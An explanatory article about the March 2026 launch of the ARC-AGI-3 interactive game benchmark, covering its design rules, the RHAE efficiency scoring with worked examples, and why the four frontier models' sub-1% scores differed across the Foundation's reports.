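# Frontier model scores at the launch of ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026)

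## The benchmark and the four models tested

On 25 March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a set of small computer games that come without instructions, and reported that four leading AI models all scored below 1% on it. In its launch report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the Foundation ranked Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro first, at 0.37%.

The other three models were Claude Opus 4.6 from Anthropic, GPT-5.4 from OpenAI and Grok 4.20 from xAI. In a revised report of April 2026, the Foundation moved Opus 4.6 into first place, at 0.50%. ARC Prize's *Results*, the Foundation's running table of scores, lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 100% in November 2026. The 0.37% therefore describes the models of early 2026 under one set of test conditions, and interpreting it requires some knowledge of what the models had to do.

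### The older puzzles

The ARC Prize Foundation, or ARC Prize, is a non-profit that builds benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing AI systems. Its founders are Mike Knoop, who co-founded the software company Zapier, and François Chollet, who created the machine-learning library Keras. Its tests all stem from a 2019 paper in which Chollet proposed measuring intelligence by how efficiently a system learns new skills, rather than how well it performs the skills it already has. The Foundation similarly defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

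ARC-AGI-1 (2019) and ARC-AGI-2 (2025) consist of static puzzles, in which everything the solver needs is visible from the start. The test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, each showing an input and the output that a hidden rule produces from it, then has to work out the rule and apply it to a new input. The grids have at most 30 by 30 cells and ten colours. ARC-AGI-2 kept this format but made the rules longer and more layered. According to the Foundation, people take about 30 seconds to solve a puzzle from the first set and about 300 seconds to solve one from the second.

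ARC-AGI-1 remained difficult for years. The winner of its first public contest, in 2020, solved roughly 20% of the hidden puzzles by brute-force search. Language models did badly until late 2024, when scores rose sharply with OpenAI's o3 and other reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Progress on ARC-AGI-2 was faster. *Gemini 3.1 Pro*, Google's February 2026 announcement of the model, reports a verified score of 77.1%, more than double its predecessor's. AI Stats, a site that collects benchmark results, lists GPT-5.4 at 73.3% and Opus 4.6 at 69.2%.

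The near-zero scores surprised people because models that had solved around three quarters of ARC-AGI-2 in February and early March scored less than 1% on ARC-AGI-3 before the end of March. Some of the drop comes from the scoring, since an ARC-AGI-2 score is the share of puzzles solved, while an ARC-AGI-3 score also falls steeply with every wasted move. The Foundation also argued that the older scores overstated the models' abilities.

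Its suspicion is that a developer can ask a model to invent new puzzles in the ARC style and solve them, check the answers automatically, train the model on the reasoning that led to correct answers, and repeat. After millions of rounds, the model would have seen something close to almost any puzzle the hidden test could contain, and would no longer need to adapt to anything new. This would not have been hard for any developer to arrange. *Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, 2026) notes that since 2024, public software has been able to generate new, verified versions of any ARC-AGI-1 training puzzle on demand.

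The Foundation's evidence is a single example from its testing of Gemini 3 Deep Think, a Google model from the generation before Gemini 3.1 Pro. Models receive ARC puzzles as grids of whole numbers, and by convention each number stands for a colour. The Foundation's prompt mentioned neither ARC-AGI nor the colour code, but the model's reasoning referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", which matches the code. This is good evidence that ARC material was in the training data. It is much weaker evidence of deliberate training on the puzzles, because the puzzles and their colours had been public for years, and the Foundation itself leaves open whether the training was incidental or intentional. The example also doesn't show how much the familiarity affected the model's score.

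### One turn of play

The Foundation responded by changing the format. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), its report on the previous year's competition, describes the move from static to interactive reasoning as the first major format change since 2019. Each ARC-AGI-3 game, which the Foundation calls an environment, is a series of increasingly difficult levels. A level ends when the player meets an undisclosed win condition. The Foundation promised "no instructions, no rules, and no stated goals" in *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026), and in the official runs models learn little more from the prompt than that they are playing a game and should win.

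At the start of a turn the player receives a frame, a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours. Sometimes several frames arrive together, to show an object sliding across the screen, say. A human sees a picture; software can read the same frame as 4,096 numbers between 0 and 15. ARC Prize's documentation lists the possible moves:

- four keys that by convention mean up, down, left and right
- a fifth key whose effect depends on the game (it may rotate something, pick it up, or set off a process)
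- a click on any one cell of the grid
- an undo, in the games that support it

Each game uses a subset of these and shows which are available. Where clicking is allowed, the player still has to discover which of the 4,096 cells respond. A separate reset command restarts the level.

The player then makes one move, and the game works out the result and returns a new frame. The Foundation wanted to test reasoning rather than reflexes, so the board does not change between moves and reaction speed does not matter.

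For scoring, an *action* is a command that affects the state of the game. Reasoning and internal tool use do not count, so a model can deliberate for ten thousand words over a single key press and use only one action. Pressing a key just to see what it does also counts as one action, and the benchmark is designed to measure how many actions such exploration takes.

A language model can't play like this unaided. It takes in text or images and outputs text, so it needs software to show it each frame, select how much of the earlier play it sees again, and pass its chosen move to the game. This software is called the *harness*. Three hundred moves produce more than 1.2 million cell values, even without animations. *Gemini Takes the Lead*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro accepts up to 1 million tokens, or word-pieces, of input. Cell values and tokens do not correspond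 exactly, but a harness that kept every frame would soon exceed the input limit, so it has to leave out some earlier play, which the model then can't use when choosing a move.

The Foundation's use of the word "harness" can mislead. In the launch report, it wrote that official scores use no harness, meaning no software built to help with these games in particular. A thin layer of code still connected the model to the game, with the same prompt for every provider. The Foundation called its set-up the "standard ARC-AGI-3 harness" in a later ARC Prize post, *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*.

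### A game called ls20

The Foundation first released ls20, one of the public environments, in July 2025 as part of a three-game preview. It needs only the four arrow keys. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025), the player navigates a map and brings a matching symbol to another object, and the symbol has to go through various transformations on the way.

*Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (Rudakov, Shock and Cowley, 2025) describes the preview version in more detail. On level 1, the player learns to move and finds an object that changes the shape of a "key"; the exit opens once the key has the right shape. Level 2 adds pellets that top up the supply of moves, and level 3 gives the key a colour as well. Later levels continue to add elements up to level 8, where the player sees only part of the map at a time. A status bar shows how many moves remain,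 and the level restarts when they run out.

The game is harder than this description makes it sound, because a new player isn't given any of it. "Key" and "exit" are names that people gave to abstract shapes after working out what they did, and the Foundation's rules forbid a recognisable picture of a key. The first press of an arrow shows the player that some block of cells has moved. The player still has to find out that the symbol matters, that one particular object changes it, and that the shrinking bar is a budget. Rudakov and colleagues stress that completing a level is the only feedback, so players get no points for getting closer to a solution.

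In another game, ft09, the player clicks to match a pattern, and in vc33 the player shifts volume between objects until their levels reach set heights.

### The design rules

The Foundation set up a small in-house studio to make the games, and most of its rules limit how much prior knowledge can help. The games may draw only on what psychologists call core knowledge, which people have from early in life: objects persist and collide, shapes have an inside and an outside, things fall and bounce, and some things act with a purpose. The rules exclude letters, numbers, clip-art and conventions such as green for "go". The games have four-character codes for names because a descriptive title might reveal the goal.

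Each game must also differ from existing video games and from the other games in the set. The Foundation considers two games too similar if one program could solve both and be at least 50% shorter than their two separate solutions combined.

The first level serves as a tutorial. It is deliberately easy for both people and machines, and it shows the player the basic interaction without explanation. Later levels should get harder by combining ideas, adding new mechanics while still requiring the old ones, so a player who clears level 1 without understanding why struggles by level 2 or 3. The studio considers it a design error to merely scale up a single mechanic. Rudakov and colleagues report that levels in the preview games already added new elements progressively while keeping the earlier ones. A full game should take a person about 20 minutes at most, and the Foundation kept only environments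 that at least two of its human testers had finished.

Another rule concerns luck and came out of the preview, where blind search could solve some of the games. The winner of the preview competition, a program called StochasticGoose, learned which moves changed the picture and preferred those. It completed 18 levels in 255,964 actions. A program by Rudakov and colleagues used no learning. It kept a map of every state it had visited and headed for the nearest untried move. Over full eight-hour runs, it solved a median of 30 of the 52 levels in six preview games. Limited to 4,000 moves per game, it solved two levels of ls20. Under the same limit, an agent built on GPT-4.1 solved five levels of the three private preview games, while random moves solved six.

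For the full benchmark, the Foundation therefore tested how far random play would get. Its software explores each level from the start, recording every distinct state it can reach and the moves that connect them. It uses this map to calculate the chance that random moves will win the level, or to set bounds on that chance if the map is too large to finish. The chance should be no higher than 1 in 10,000. As a further check, random agents play for up to a million moves and must not beat any level after the tutorial.

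The Foundation gives tutorial levels more leeway, accepting that random agents will sometimes complete them. The chance of winning ls20's first level at random is exactly 1 in 355, about 28 times the threshold. Clearing a first level is therefore weak evidence that a model has understood anything, though luck is unlikely to explain clearing a fourth.

### Three sets of games

ARC-AGI-3 has 135 environments in three sets. The public set has 25, which anyone can play. The semi-private set has 55 unpublished environments, which the Foundation uses to test commercial models through their providers' interfaces. This carries a small risk of leaks because the games pass through the providers' computers. The fully private set has the other 55, which the Foundation guards more tightly and reserves for its prize competition. All the official launch scores come from the semi-private set.

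The Foundation made the private games considerably harder than the public ones, for people as well as for AI, and chose mechanics that overlap little with those in the public games. This design draws on experience with the older puzzles. If hidden tests closely resemble public examples, a developer can generate endless practice material from the examples and raise a model's score without making it any better at handling novelty. ARC-AGI-2 had about ten public tasks for each private one, while ARC-AGI-3 has more than four private environments for each public one. The Foundation describes the public games as a demonstration, not as training material.

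It also refuses to report public-set scores on its official leaderboard. To show why, it released a program that scores 100% on all 25 public games by replaying moves recorded from human players.

The secrecy makes the results harder to check. Stanford AIMS Lab's *ARC-AGI-3*, a catalogue entry on the benchmark, notes that the Foundation publishes game-by-game results for the public environments but only totals for the others. Outsiders can watch Opus 4.6 or Gemini 3.1 Pro fail at a public game move by move, but the 0.37% score comes from harder games that they have never seen.

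## How the score is calculated and what 0.37% amounts to

Gemini 3.1 Pro's 0.37% is its score on Relative Human Action Efficiency, or RHAE (pronounced "ray"). The Foundation uses this measure to compare the number of actions a model spends on each level with the number a person needed. A model that clears a level but takes far more actions than the person loses most of the marks, so a model that cleared two levels can end up with the same total as one that cleared several dozen. The 0.37% is therefore not the share of games won or levels cleared.

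### From actions to a total

Every level has a human baseline, the action count that earns full marks. At launch this was the count of the second-best tester on that level, out of about ten members of the public who were seeing the game for the first time. If *h* is the baseline and *a* is the model's own count, then:

level score = (min(1, *h*/*a*))²

Suppose the baseline is 10 actions. A model that takes 10 actions scores 100%, one that takes 20 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* gives the same figures. The "min" in the formula caps the score at 100%, so a model that finishes in 5 actions also scores 100%. A level that a model doesn't finish scores zero, however close the model came.

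Exploratory moves count against the model, but the human baseline includes them too, since the testers had no instructions either.

Level scores then combine into a game score. Level 1 counts once, level 2 twice, level 3 three times and so on:

game score = (1 × *S*₁ + 2 × *S*₂ + … + *n* × *S*ₙ) / (1 + 2 + … + *n*)

Here *S*₁ is the score on level 1 and *n* is the number of levels. In a five-level game, level 1 counts for 1/15 of the game's score and level 5 counts for 5/15. The Foundation gives the early levels less weight because they are easy by design and a player can sometimes pass them by chance.

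Unfinished levels add nothing to the numerator but still count in the denominator. *Workspace Optimization* (2026), a paper on training AI agents, describes the official scoring code this way and calls completion a hard ceiling. A model that plays the first four of five levels perfectly but doesn't finish the fifth can score at most 10/15, or 66.7%.

The total is the unweighted average of the game scores, and official runs use the 55 semi-private games. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026) records that the baseline and the cap both changed on 14 April 2026, but the 0.37% was calculated under the launch rules.

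An invented five-level game shows the arithmetic. The model takes as many actions as the baseline on level 1, twice the baseline on level 2 and four times the baseline on level 3, and then gets stuck on level 4.

| Level | Weight | Baseline | Model's actions | Level score | Adds to game score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/15 | 8 | 8 | 100% | 6.67% |
| 2 | 2/15 | 15 | 30 | 25% | 3.33% |
| 3 | 3/15 | 20 | 80 | 6.25% | 1.25% |
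| 4 | 4/15 | 30 | unfinished | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | 5/15 | 40 | not reached | 0% | 0% |

The model cleared three of the game's five levels and scored 11.25%. Level 3 has three times the weight of level 1 but added less than a fifth as many points, because the model played it slowly. If the model scored zero in the other 54 games, its overall score would be 0.20%.

### Decoding 0.37%

Gemini 3.1 Pro's total score across the 55 games in the semi-private set was about 20% of the full marks for a single game (0.37% × 55).

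In a five-level game, clearing the first level at human efficiency earns 1/15 (6.7%) of the game's score, which is 0.12 percentage points of the total. Clearing the first level of three such games at that efficiency gives a total of 0.36%. Clearing the first two levels of one game gives the same total, because their weights add up to 3/15.

A model could also score about 0.37% by finishing one game and nothing else. If it used 2.2 times the baseline's actions on every level, it would score about 21% on each level and on the game as a whole, for a total of 0.38%. This would be much more impressive than completing the first levels of three games, because the model would have worked out the goal, learned each new mechanic and combined them all on the last level. A few quick wins on tutorial levels might be partly luck.

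A model could also score about 0.37% by playing slowly across many games. Clearing the first level of twelve games at twice the baseline would score 0.36%. Clearing the first level of all 55 games at four and a quarter times the baseline would score 0.37%.

Completing one whole game at human efficiency would be worth 1.8%, nearly five times Gemini 3.1 Pro's score. The first three levels alone of a five-level game, at the same efficiency, would be worth 0.73%. The model therefore didn't get far in any game while playing as efficiently as a human. It did finish at least one level, because a model that finishes none scores exactly zero.

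A score based on so few marks is also unstable. Under the testing policy in *ARC Prize Verified*, the ARC Prize Foundation uses a single run rather than an average of several. Completing one more first level at human efficiency would have raised the score from 0.37% to 0.49%. *ObjectNav Revisited* (Batra, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2020) describes the same weakness in the robot-navigation measure on which the Foundation modelled RHAE. When a near miss earns nothing, a robot that sometimes stops just inside the target area and sometimes just outside it gets very different scores for almost identical trips, so researchers need an unnecessarily large number of trials before they can trust the average. The semi-private set has 55 games, which is too few for a stable score when the models score nothing on most of them.

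### Games with more than five levels

The calculations so far use the formula in the ARC Prize Foundation's report, *ARC-AGI-3*, which sets the number of levels at five. But the report's design rules require at least six, and the public games have between six and ten, according to the table of human results in the Foundation's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*. *Schema* (2026), which tests an AI agent on all 25 public games, counts 183 levels, an average of 7.3 per game.

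Early levels count for less in games with more levels. In a six-level game the weights add up to 21, so completing the first level at human efficiency earns 4.8% of that game's score and adds 0.09 percentage points to the total. Doing this in three such games gives a total of only 0.26%, while four give 0.35% and five give 0.43%. Completing the first two levels of a single game is no longer enough to reach 0.37%.

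The slower routes also become harder. A model would need to clear 17 first levels at twice the baseline, instead of 12. If it cleared all 55 first levels, it could take only 3.6 times the baseline on each. Only the example of finishing a whole game at 2.2 times the baseline stays the same, because the weights of a complete game always add up to 100%.

If each game has seven levels, close to the public average, 0.37% corresponds to completing between five and six first levels at human efficiency. If each has ten, the length of the longest public game, it corresponds to eleven. So if the semi-private games are about as long as the public ones, "three tutorial levels" is too low an estimate, and five or six would be closer for a model that completed only tutorials, at human efficiency.

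The score depends heavily on how many levels are counted. *Witness* (2026), another benchmark, applies RHAE to a set of puzzle games with twenty levels each, but its headline score covers only the first five, to emphasise introductory performance. A model that clears level 1 at the reference pace and then gets stuck earns 6.7% of a game on the headline score, but 0.5% on the twenty-level score, which *Witness* also reports.

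### The limit on actions

In official runs, the Foundation also applies a rule that is not in the formula: it stops a model once it has taken five times as many actions as the human count for a level. It does this because running a leading model through the full set without a limit would cost tens of thousands of dollars in fees.

At launch the Foundation acknowledged that the limit might lower scores somewhat. Its revised report calls the difference negligible because the score falls with the square of the action count, so levels finished past the limit would have earned very little. A level finished at the limit earns (1/5)², or 4%, assuming that the limit and the score use the same human action count. Without the limit, a level finished at ten times the baseline would have earned 1%.

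This is true of the level on which the model runs out of actions. But levels come in a fixed order, so if the Foundation stops a model on level 2 of a five-level game, the model can't attempt levels 3 to 5, which carry 12/15 of the marks.

A model might clear level 1 at the baseline, need six times the baseline to work out level 2, and then, having understood the game, play the remaining three levels at twice the baseline. It would score 27% without the limit, but the limit stops it partway through level 2 and leaves it with 6.7%. Level 2 accounts for less than half a point of the loss, and the other 20 points come from the three levels the model never reached. Across 55 games, stopping this one game early lowers the average score by 0.37 points, which equals Gemini 3.1 Pro's entire launch score.

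Such a player is possible because later levels reuse what earlier levels taught. Human testers showed a similar pattern in the public game cd82. Two of the eleven could not get past level 2, but most of those who did finished the game, which the Foundation attributes to a steep start. This suggests that a struggle on level 2 is a poor guide to how someone would play level 5, though it isn't evidence that anyone needed more than five times the baseline.

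The limit is tightest on short levels. According to the Foundation, the first level of vc33 takes fewer than five actions. With a baseline of four, a model would have 20 clicks to work out the game before its run at that game ended. People managed the level in four, so it is not very obscure, but 20 clicks would leave little room for methodical testing.

The Foundation's argument holds for a model that is slow throughout. If such a model would have needed at least five times the baseline on every remaining level, those levels could have added at most 4% of their weight. In the five-level example, that is 3.2% of the game for levels 3 to 5 together, or 0.06 points of the total. The limit substantially lowers the score only for a model that learns slowly and then plays well. The totals alone are not enough to tell whether any of the launch models did this.

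The limit also restricts how many levels a low-scoring model could have completed slowly. Each completed level earns at least 4%, so a model with a total of 0.37% in five-level games can have completed at most 66 of the 275 levels, or 24%. To reach that maximum, it would have to complete all 55 first levels and 11 second levels, each right at the limit. The maximum stays near a quarter for games of six or seven levels.

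### The dispute over squaring and the cap

Critics objected that the formula makes weak play hard to distinguish from no play. The forum user momom2 argued that the measure penalizes below-human play quadratically "for no reason" and gives extra weight to the hardest levels, so it is most informative about models already close to human performance. In the same post, which discusses the April version of the rules, momom2 described RHAE as close to a binary test of whether a model matches the best human.

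A model that takes one and a half times the baseline gets 44% for the level, and one that takes three times the baseline gets 11%, so "binary" goes too far. But momom2 is right about where the scale has its detail. The score falls 75 points between the baseline and twice the baseline, which leaves only 25 points to distinguish all slower play.

The Foundation intends a system that tries everything until something works to earn little. It uses the action count as a proxy for, among other things, how much data a player needs and how much risk it takes. With a linear level score of *h*/*a*, a model that took twice as many actions as a person would still score 50%. The Foundation thought this too generous to separate near-human play from clearly worse play.

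Brute force on the scale of the 2025 preview would score almost nothing under either a linear or a squared rule. StochasticGoose, which won the preview competition, averaged about 14,200 actions per completed level. If a person needs 50 actions for such a level, the linear score is 0.35% and the squared score is about 0.001%. In an official run, the action limit would have stopped the program long before it took that many actions. Squaring matters mainly for models that take two to five times the baseline number of actions, which are inefficient but not searching blindly.

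In that range, squaring can also change which model scores higher. One first level completed at human efficiency is worth as much as sixteen first levels completed at four times the baseline, whereas a linear score would equate it with four. A model with two quick successes therefore beats a model with sixteen slow ones under RHAE, but would lose to it under a linear score. Which of the two shows more ability depends on what the reader wants to know.

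#### The robot-navigation measure

The Foundation also cites SPL ("success weighted by path length") as the inspiration for RHAE. *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents* (Anderson, Chang and colleagues, 2018) proposed SPL for robots that have to find their way to a goal. Each trial scores zero if the robot fails. If it succeeds, the trial scores the length of the shortest possible route divided by the length of the route the robot took. The final score is the average over all trials. A robot that always arrives but travels twice as far as necessary gets 0.5, and so does one that arrives in only half its trials but takes the shortest route each time it does.

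SPL does not square the efficiency ratio, yet Anderson and colleagues considered it "a rather stringent measure" and expected 0.5 to be a good result in complex surroundings that the robot had not seen before. But SPL compares the robot's path with the shortest one, which nobody exploring for the first time is likely to find, whereas RHAE compares the model with a person who also had to explore.

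These two changes work against each other. Suppose that a person new to a level takes twice as many actions as the shortest solution:

- A model that matches the person gets 100% under RHAE and 50% under SPL.
- At twice the person's count, both measures give 25%.
- At four times, RHAE gives 6% and SPL gives 12.5%.

RHAE gives higher scores than SPL to models near human level and lower scores to models far below it. SPL is therefore good support for combining success with efficiency in general, but none for squaring the efficiency ratio.

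The two measures also deal with luck differently. Anderson and colleagues wanted a robot to declare that it had arrived, so that it couldn't succeed by stumbling on the goal. An ARC-AGI-3 level ends automatically when the player meets the win condition, whether or not the player knows why, so the score limits the credit for lucky wins by giving early levels a low weight.

RHAE also inherits some known faults from SPL. Batra and colleagues note that under SPL, a robot that travels 30 metres and stops just short of the target scores zero, the same as a robot that never moves. Under RHAE, a model one key press away from finishing a level also scores zero for that level. They also note that short routes leave less room for error than long ones. Three wasted actions cut the level score to 33% if the baseline is 4 actions, but only to 89% if it is 50.

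The Foundation scores each level separately so that long levels don't dominate a game's score, although this makes the scores on short levels very sensitive to small slips. Level 6 of vc33, for example, takes about 50 actions, ten times as many as level 1. If the score used the total number of actions in a game, a small slip on level 6 could outweigh a serious one on level 1.

#### The cap

The Foundation capped level scores to limit the effect of freak results. If a person needs 20 actions and a model finds a loophole that takes 2, the uncapped ratio is 10 and its square is 100, so that one level would outweigh the rest of the game.

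At launch, each level's score was capped at the baseline, so a player could not make up for a bad level by beating the baseline on others. In a five-level game, a player who used half the baseline number of actions on the first four levels and one and a half times the baseline on the last would score 81%. The ARC Prize Foundation acknowledged this problem when it raised the cap to 115% in April 2026, after seeing players beat the baseline by a wide margin on every level but one and still miss 100%.

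None of this affects the 0.37% much. The cap applies to players who are faster than the baseline, and even momom2, who objects to it in principle, says it doesn't really matter. Under the April rules, a model that clears only the first level of a game still can't earn more than that level's weight. Squaring and the weights are what shrink a weak player's score.

### The same play under other rules

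A linear score would keep the weights but not square the efficiency. A plain count would be the share of levels completed, regardless of efficiency. In the invented game with three cleared levels, the score would rise from 11.25% to 18.3% under the linear rule and to 60% under the plain count. The table applies the same rules to the possible ways of reaching 0.37%, again assuming 55 games of five levels each.

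| What the model did | RHAE at launch | Linear score | Levels completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 first levels at the baseline | 0.36% | 0.36% | 1.1% |
| 1 whole game at 2.2 times the baseline | 0.38% | 0.83% | 1.8% |
| 12 first levels at twice the baseline | 0.36% | 0.73% | 4.4% |
| 55 first levels at 4.25 times the baseline | 0.37% | 1.6% | 20% |

The scores would still be very low without squaring. A model can't take more than five times the baseline number of actions on a level it completes, so removing the square can multiply its total by no more than five. Gemini 3.1 Pro's 0.37% would have been at most 1.85%. The total is low mainly because the model left most levels unfinished, at least three quarters of them by the calculation above.

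The plain count separates the four performances far better, ranging from 1.1% to 20%. But it also distorts the comparison, because it counts a tutorial level the same as the last level of a game. The model that slowly cleared 55 tutorials scores eleven times as high as the one that solved a whole game, although solving the game may well have taken more understanding.

No single number describes all four cases well. Anderson and colleagues recommended SPL as the main measure for robots but encouraged researchers to publish others too, such as the robot's final distance from the goal. For ARC-AGI-3, the number of levels completed would be the obvious measure to publish alongside RHAE. The Foundation publishes only totals for the semi-private games, so outsiders can't work out which row of the table Gemini 3.1 Pro's run most resembled.

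## The official test runs and which model led

In March and April 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation published three rankings of the same four models on the semi-private games, each with a different model in first place. Gemini 3.1 Pro led in the launch report of 24 March, GPT-5.4 led on that week's leaderboard on the Foundation's website, and Claude Opus 4.6 led in the revised April report.

### How the Foundation ran the models

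The ARC Prize Foundation reached each model through its provider's API (application programming interface), a paid service that lets outside software send text to a model and receive a reply. Its current testing policy requires providers to agree not to keep any data from the tests, because a company that kept the games could train on them. The policy also limits official tests of commercial models to services that earn more than $10 million a month, on the reasoning that a company with that many paying customers has to make a model good at more than one benchmark.

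Every model got the same system prompt, a standing instruction that comes before the first turn. The launch version tells the model in five short sentences that it is playing a game and that its goal is to win. It instructs the model to give "the exact action you want to take" and explains that the game will carry out the last action in the reply. It ends with "Your entire reply will be carried to the next turn."

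The fifth sentence mattered a good deal because a model's private reasoning is not part of its reply. A model could keep an idea for later turns only by writing it down next to its move. Only some models did this. GPT and Gemini would not "think out loud" under the original prompt, according to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a thread of posts about a later Anthropic model. They replied with just a command such as "ACTION1", so they had no notes to read on the next turn.

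ARC Prize concluded that this had limited what it could learn from the runs. On 1 June it announced a new prompt that explicitly tells models their context will carry forward. It did not retest the six models it had already run, because that would have cost an estimated $40,000. The launch scores therefore all come from the old prompt, under which GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro played without notes, while Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.20 could keep them.

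The third sentence is a request for an action, and a reply that contains only an action follows it exactly. A model trained to answer exact requests briefly would lose its notes for that reason alone, though it is arguably fair to expect a capable player to see what the fifth sentence is good for. The launch runs don't show how many points GPT-5.4 and Gemini lost this way, but the ranking partly reflects how the models tend to format their replies.

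The Foundation gave the models no tools, such as code execution. It is especially strict about web search, because a model's search queries could leak the private games. However, it could not see what happened on the provider's side of the API, where, according to the launch report, a model might have been using its own tools.

The models also ran at different settings. The official entries are for Opus 4.6 at "Max" and GPT-5.4 at "High", which are the companies' own labels for how much a model reasons before it replies. The labels aren't comparable between companies, and the setting can change a model's score substantially. On the static puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, ARC Prize measured Opus 4.8 at 62.2% on its lowest setting and 72.1% on High. The launch table has only one setting for each model, so it doesn't show whether different settings would have changed the order.

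The launch report describes the semi-private games as considerably harder than the public ones, but the ARC Prize Foundation now says in its testing policy that it expects systems to score higher on the semi-private set. The scores from this period support the launch report. Opus 4.8, for instance, scored 4.9% on the public games and about 1.5% on the semi-private ones, a difference that ARC Prize attributed to the public games being easier by design.

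### What the runs cost

The forum user brianpeiris posted a copy of the leaderboard with the cost of each run: $2,200 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, $3,800 for Grok 4.20, $5,200 for GPT-5.4 and $8,900 for Opus 4.6. Over 55 games, that is $40 to $162 a game. For comparison, the post lists the cost of a human player as about $250.

These figures are second-hand, but they are consistent with what ARC Prize has published. The four runs cost $20,100 in total, and ARC Prize estimated in June that repeating its first six runs would cost $40,000. The other two were presumably runs of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, the successors it had tested by then, which would leave nearly $10,000 for each. That is high but believable, since the Opus 4.8 run cost more than $10,000.

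Ten thousand dollars is also the most the Foundation allows for a run. On launch day, TBPN Digest's *ARC Prize launches ARC-AGI v3* (2026) described the cap as a way to keep AI companies from overwhelming the benchmark with computing power. The notes to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* add that the chart leaves out systems above the limit and that unfinished tasks count as wrong.

Opus 4.6 used 89% of the cap, so the cap probably didn't cut any of the launch runs short. When Opus 4.8 exceeded it, ARC Prize still published the score but announced a strict maximum per game for future runs.

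Higher spending did not reliably produce a higher score. The Opus run cost four times as much as the Gemini run but scored 0.12 points lower in the launch report and 0.10 points higher in the revised one.

### Three sets of scores

| Model | Launch report, 24 March | Leaderboard, launch week | Revised report, April |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | **0.37%** | 0.2% | 0.40% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.26% | **0.3%** | 0.20% |
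| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.25% | 0.2% | **0.50%** |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.00% | 0.0% | 0.10% |

The figures in the middle column come from the copy by brianpeiris, who called them success rates, although RHAE doesn't measure the share of games won. They have only one decimal place, which accounts for most of the difference from the launch report. GPT-5.4's 0.26% rounds to 0.3%. Opus 4.6's 0.25% could appear as 0.2% if the exact figure was slightly lower.

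Gemini's score is the exception, because 0.37% rounds to 0.4%, while the leaderboard lists 0.2%, which means a score below 0.25%. The two figures therefore differ by more than 0.11 points, about the size of Gemini's lead over GPT-5.4 in the launch report.

In the launch announcement, ARC Prize wrote, "Humans score 100%. Frontier AI scores 0.26%." On the leaderboard, 0.26% is the best score, held by GPT-5.4. In the launch report, it is neither the best score nor the average, which is 0.22%. The median of the report's four scores, 0.255%, would also round to 0.26%, but a headline about frontier AI more naturally uses the top score. ARC Prize therefore probably used the same figures for the announcement as for the leaderboard, with Gemini below GPT-5.4.

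The Foundation seems to have had two scores for Gemini in the week of the launch, 0.37% in the launch report and 0.2% on the leaderboard. The leaderboard may have used an incomplete run and counted the games Gemini hadn't finished as wrong, or someone may have run the model twice. The revised report gives 0.40%, which is much closer to the launch report's figure and suggests that it was the more accurate of the two.

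### The rule change of 14 April

Three weeks after the launch, the ARC Prize Foundation changed how it calculates RHAE. By then it had received nearly a million scorecards from people and programs playing the public games, and it named two problems that the scorecards had revealed.

The first was luck. In at least one level, players had to make an early choice without knowing which option was better, and those who chose wrong could no longer finish in the fewest possible actions. The launch rules compared each player with the second-best tester on the level, who on a level like this might have guessed right. The Foundation therefore changed the comparison to the median tester among those who had completed the level.

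The April rules can give a slow model a much higher score. Suppose the second-best tester finished a level in 10 actions, the median tester in 15, and a model in 40. The model would score 6.25% for the level under the launch rules and 14.1% under the April rules.

The other problem was that, under the old cap, one slow level kept even a very fast player below 100%. The Foundation raised the maximum score for a single level to 115%, so a fast level can now make up for a slow one. It also capped each game's score at the combined weight of the levels completed, so that the change wouldn't inflate the scores of players who never finish.

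The ARC Prize Foundation describes the 115% limit in two slightly different ways. In its scoring documentation, a level can earn at most 1.15. The formula in the revised report applies the limit before squaring, which makes the maximum 1.15², or about 1.32. A player who needs half the baseline's actions on four levels and one and a half times the baseline on the fifth earns 81% under the launch rules. With the same baselines, that play would now earn 91% under the documentation's limit and 100% under the report's formula. The difference hardly matters for the launch models, because the per-game cap removes the bonus from anyone who completes only a few levels quickly.

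#### Why the new rules can't lower a score

For the same moves, a model's score under the April rules is always at least as high as under the launch rules, because none of the changes can lower it.

The new baseline never asks for fewer actions than the old one. The ARC Prize Foundation uses the upper median, which means that it takes the slower of the two middle players when their number is even. If two or three testers completed a level, the upper median is second place, the same tester as before. If four or five did, it is third place, and if ten did, it is sixth. At least two people completed every level, so the baseline either stays where it was or becomes more generous. In symbols, with *h* as the old baseline, *h′* as the new one and *a* as the model's action count:

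old level score = (min(1, *h*/*a*))²

new level score = (min(1.15, *h′*/*a*))², where *h′* ≥ *h*

Both terms in the new formula are at least as large as the ones they replace. This holds if the limit of 1.15 applies after squaring, because 1.15 is still above the old limit of 1.

The new cap on each game can't lower a score either, because it equals the combined weight of the completed levels. Under the launch rules, a completed level earned at most its own weight, so no game score could exceed that total.

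### Why did GPT-5.4's score fall?

GPT-5.4's score nevertheless fell from 0.26% in the launch report to 0.20% in the revised one. The new rules can't have caused the drop, so something else must have changed as well.

The fall in GPT-5.4's score may be smaller than it looks, because the Foundation probably rounded the revised scores to one decimal place and then added a zero. All four end in zero, which would happen by chance only about once in 10,000 times if they had been calculated to two decimal places. If they were rounded, GPT-5.4's revised score could be anywhere from 0.15% to 0.25%, and the fall could be less than 0.01 percentage points.

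But the score would still have dropped, unless the Foundation cut 0.26% to 0.2% instead of rounding it. That is possible, though the launch-week leaderboard showed the same 0.26% rounded up to 0.3%.

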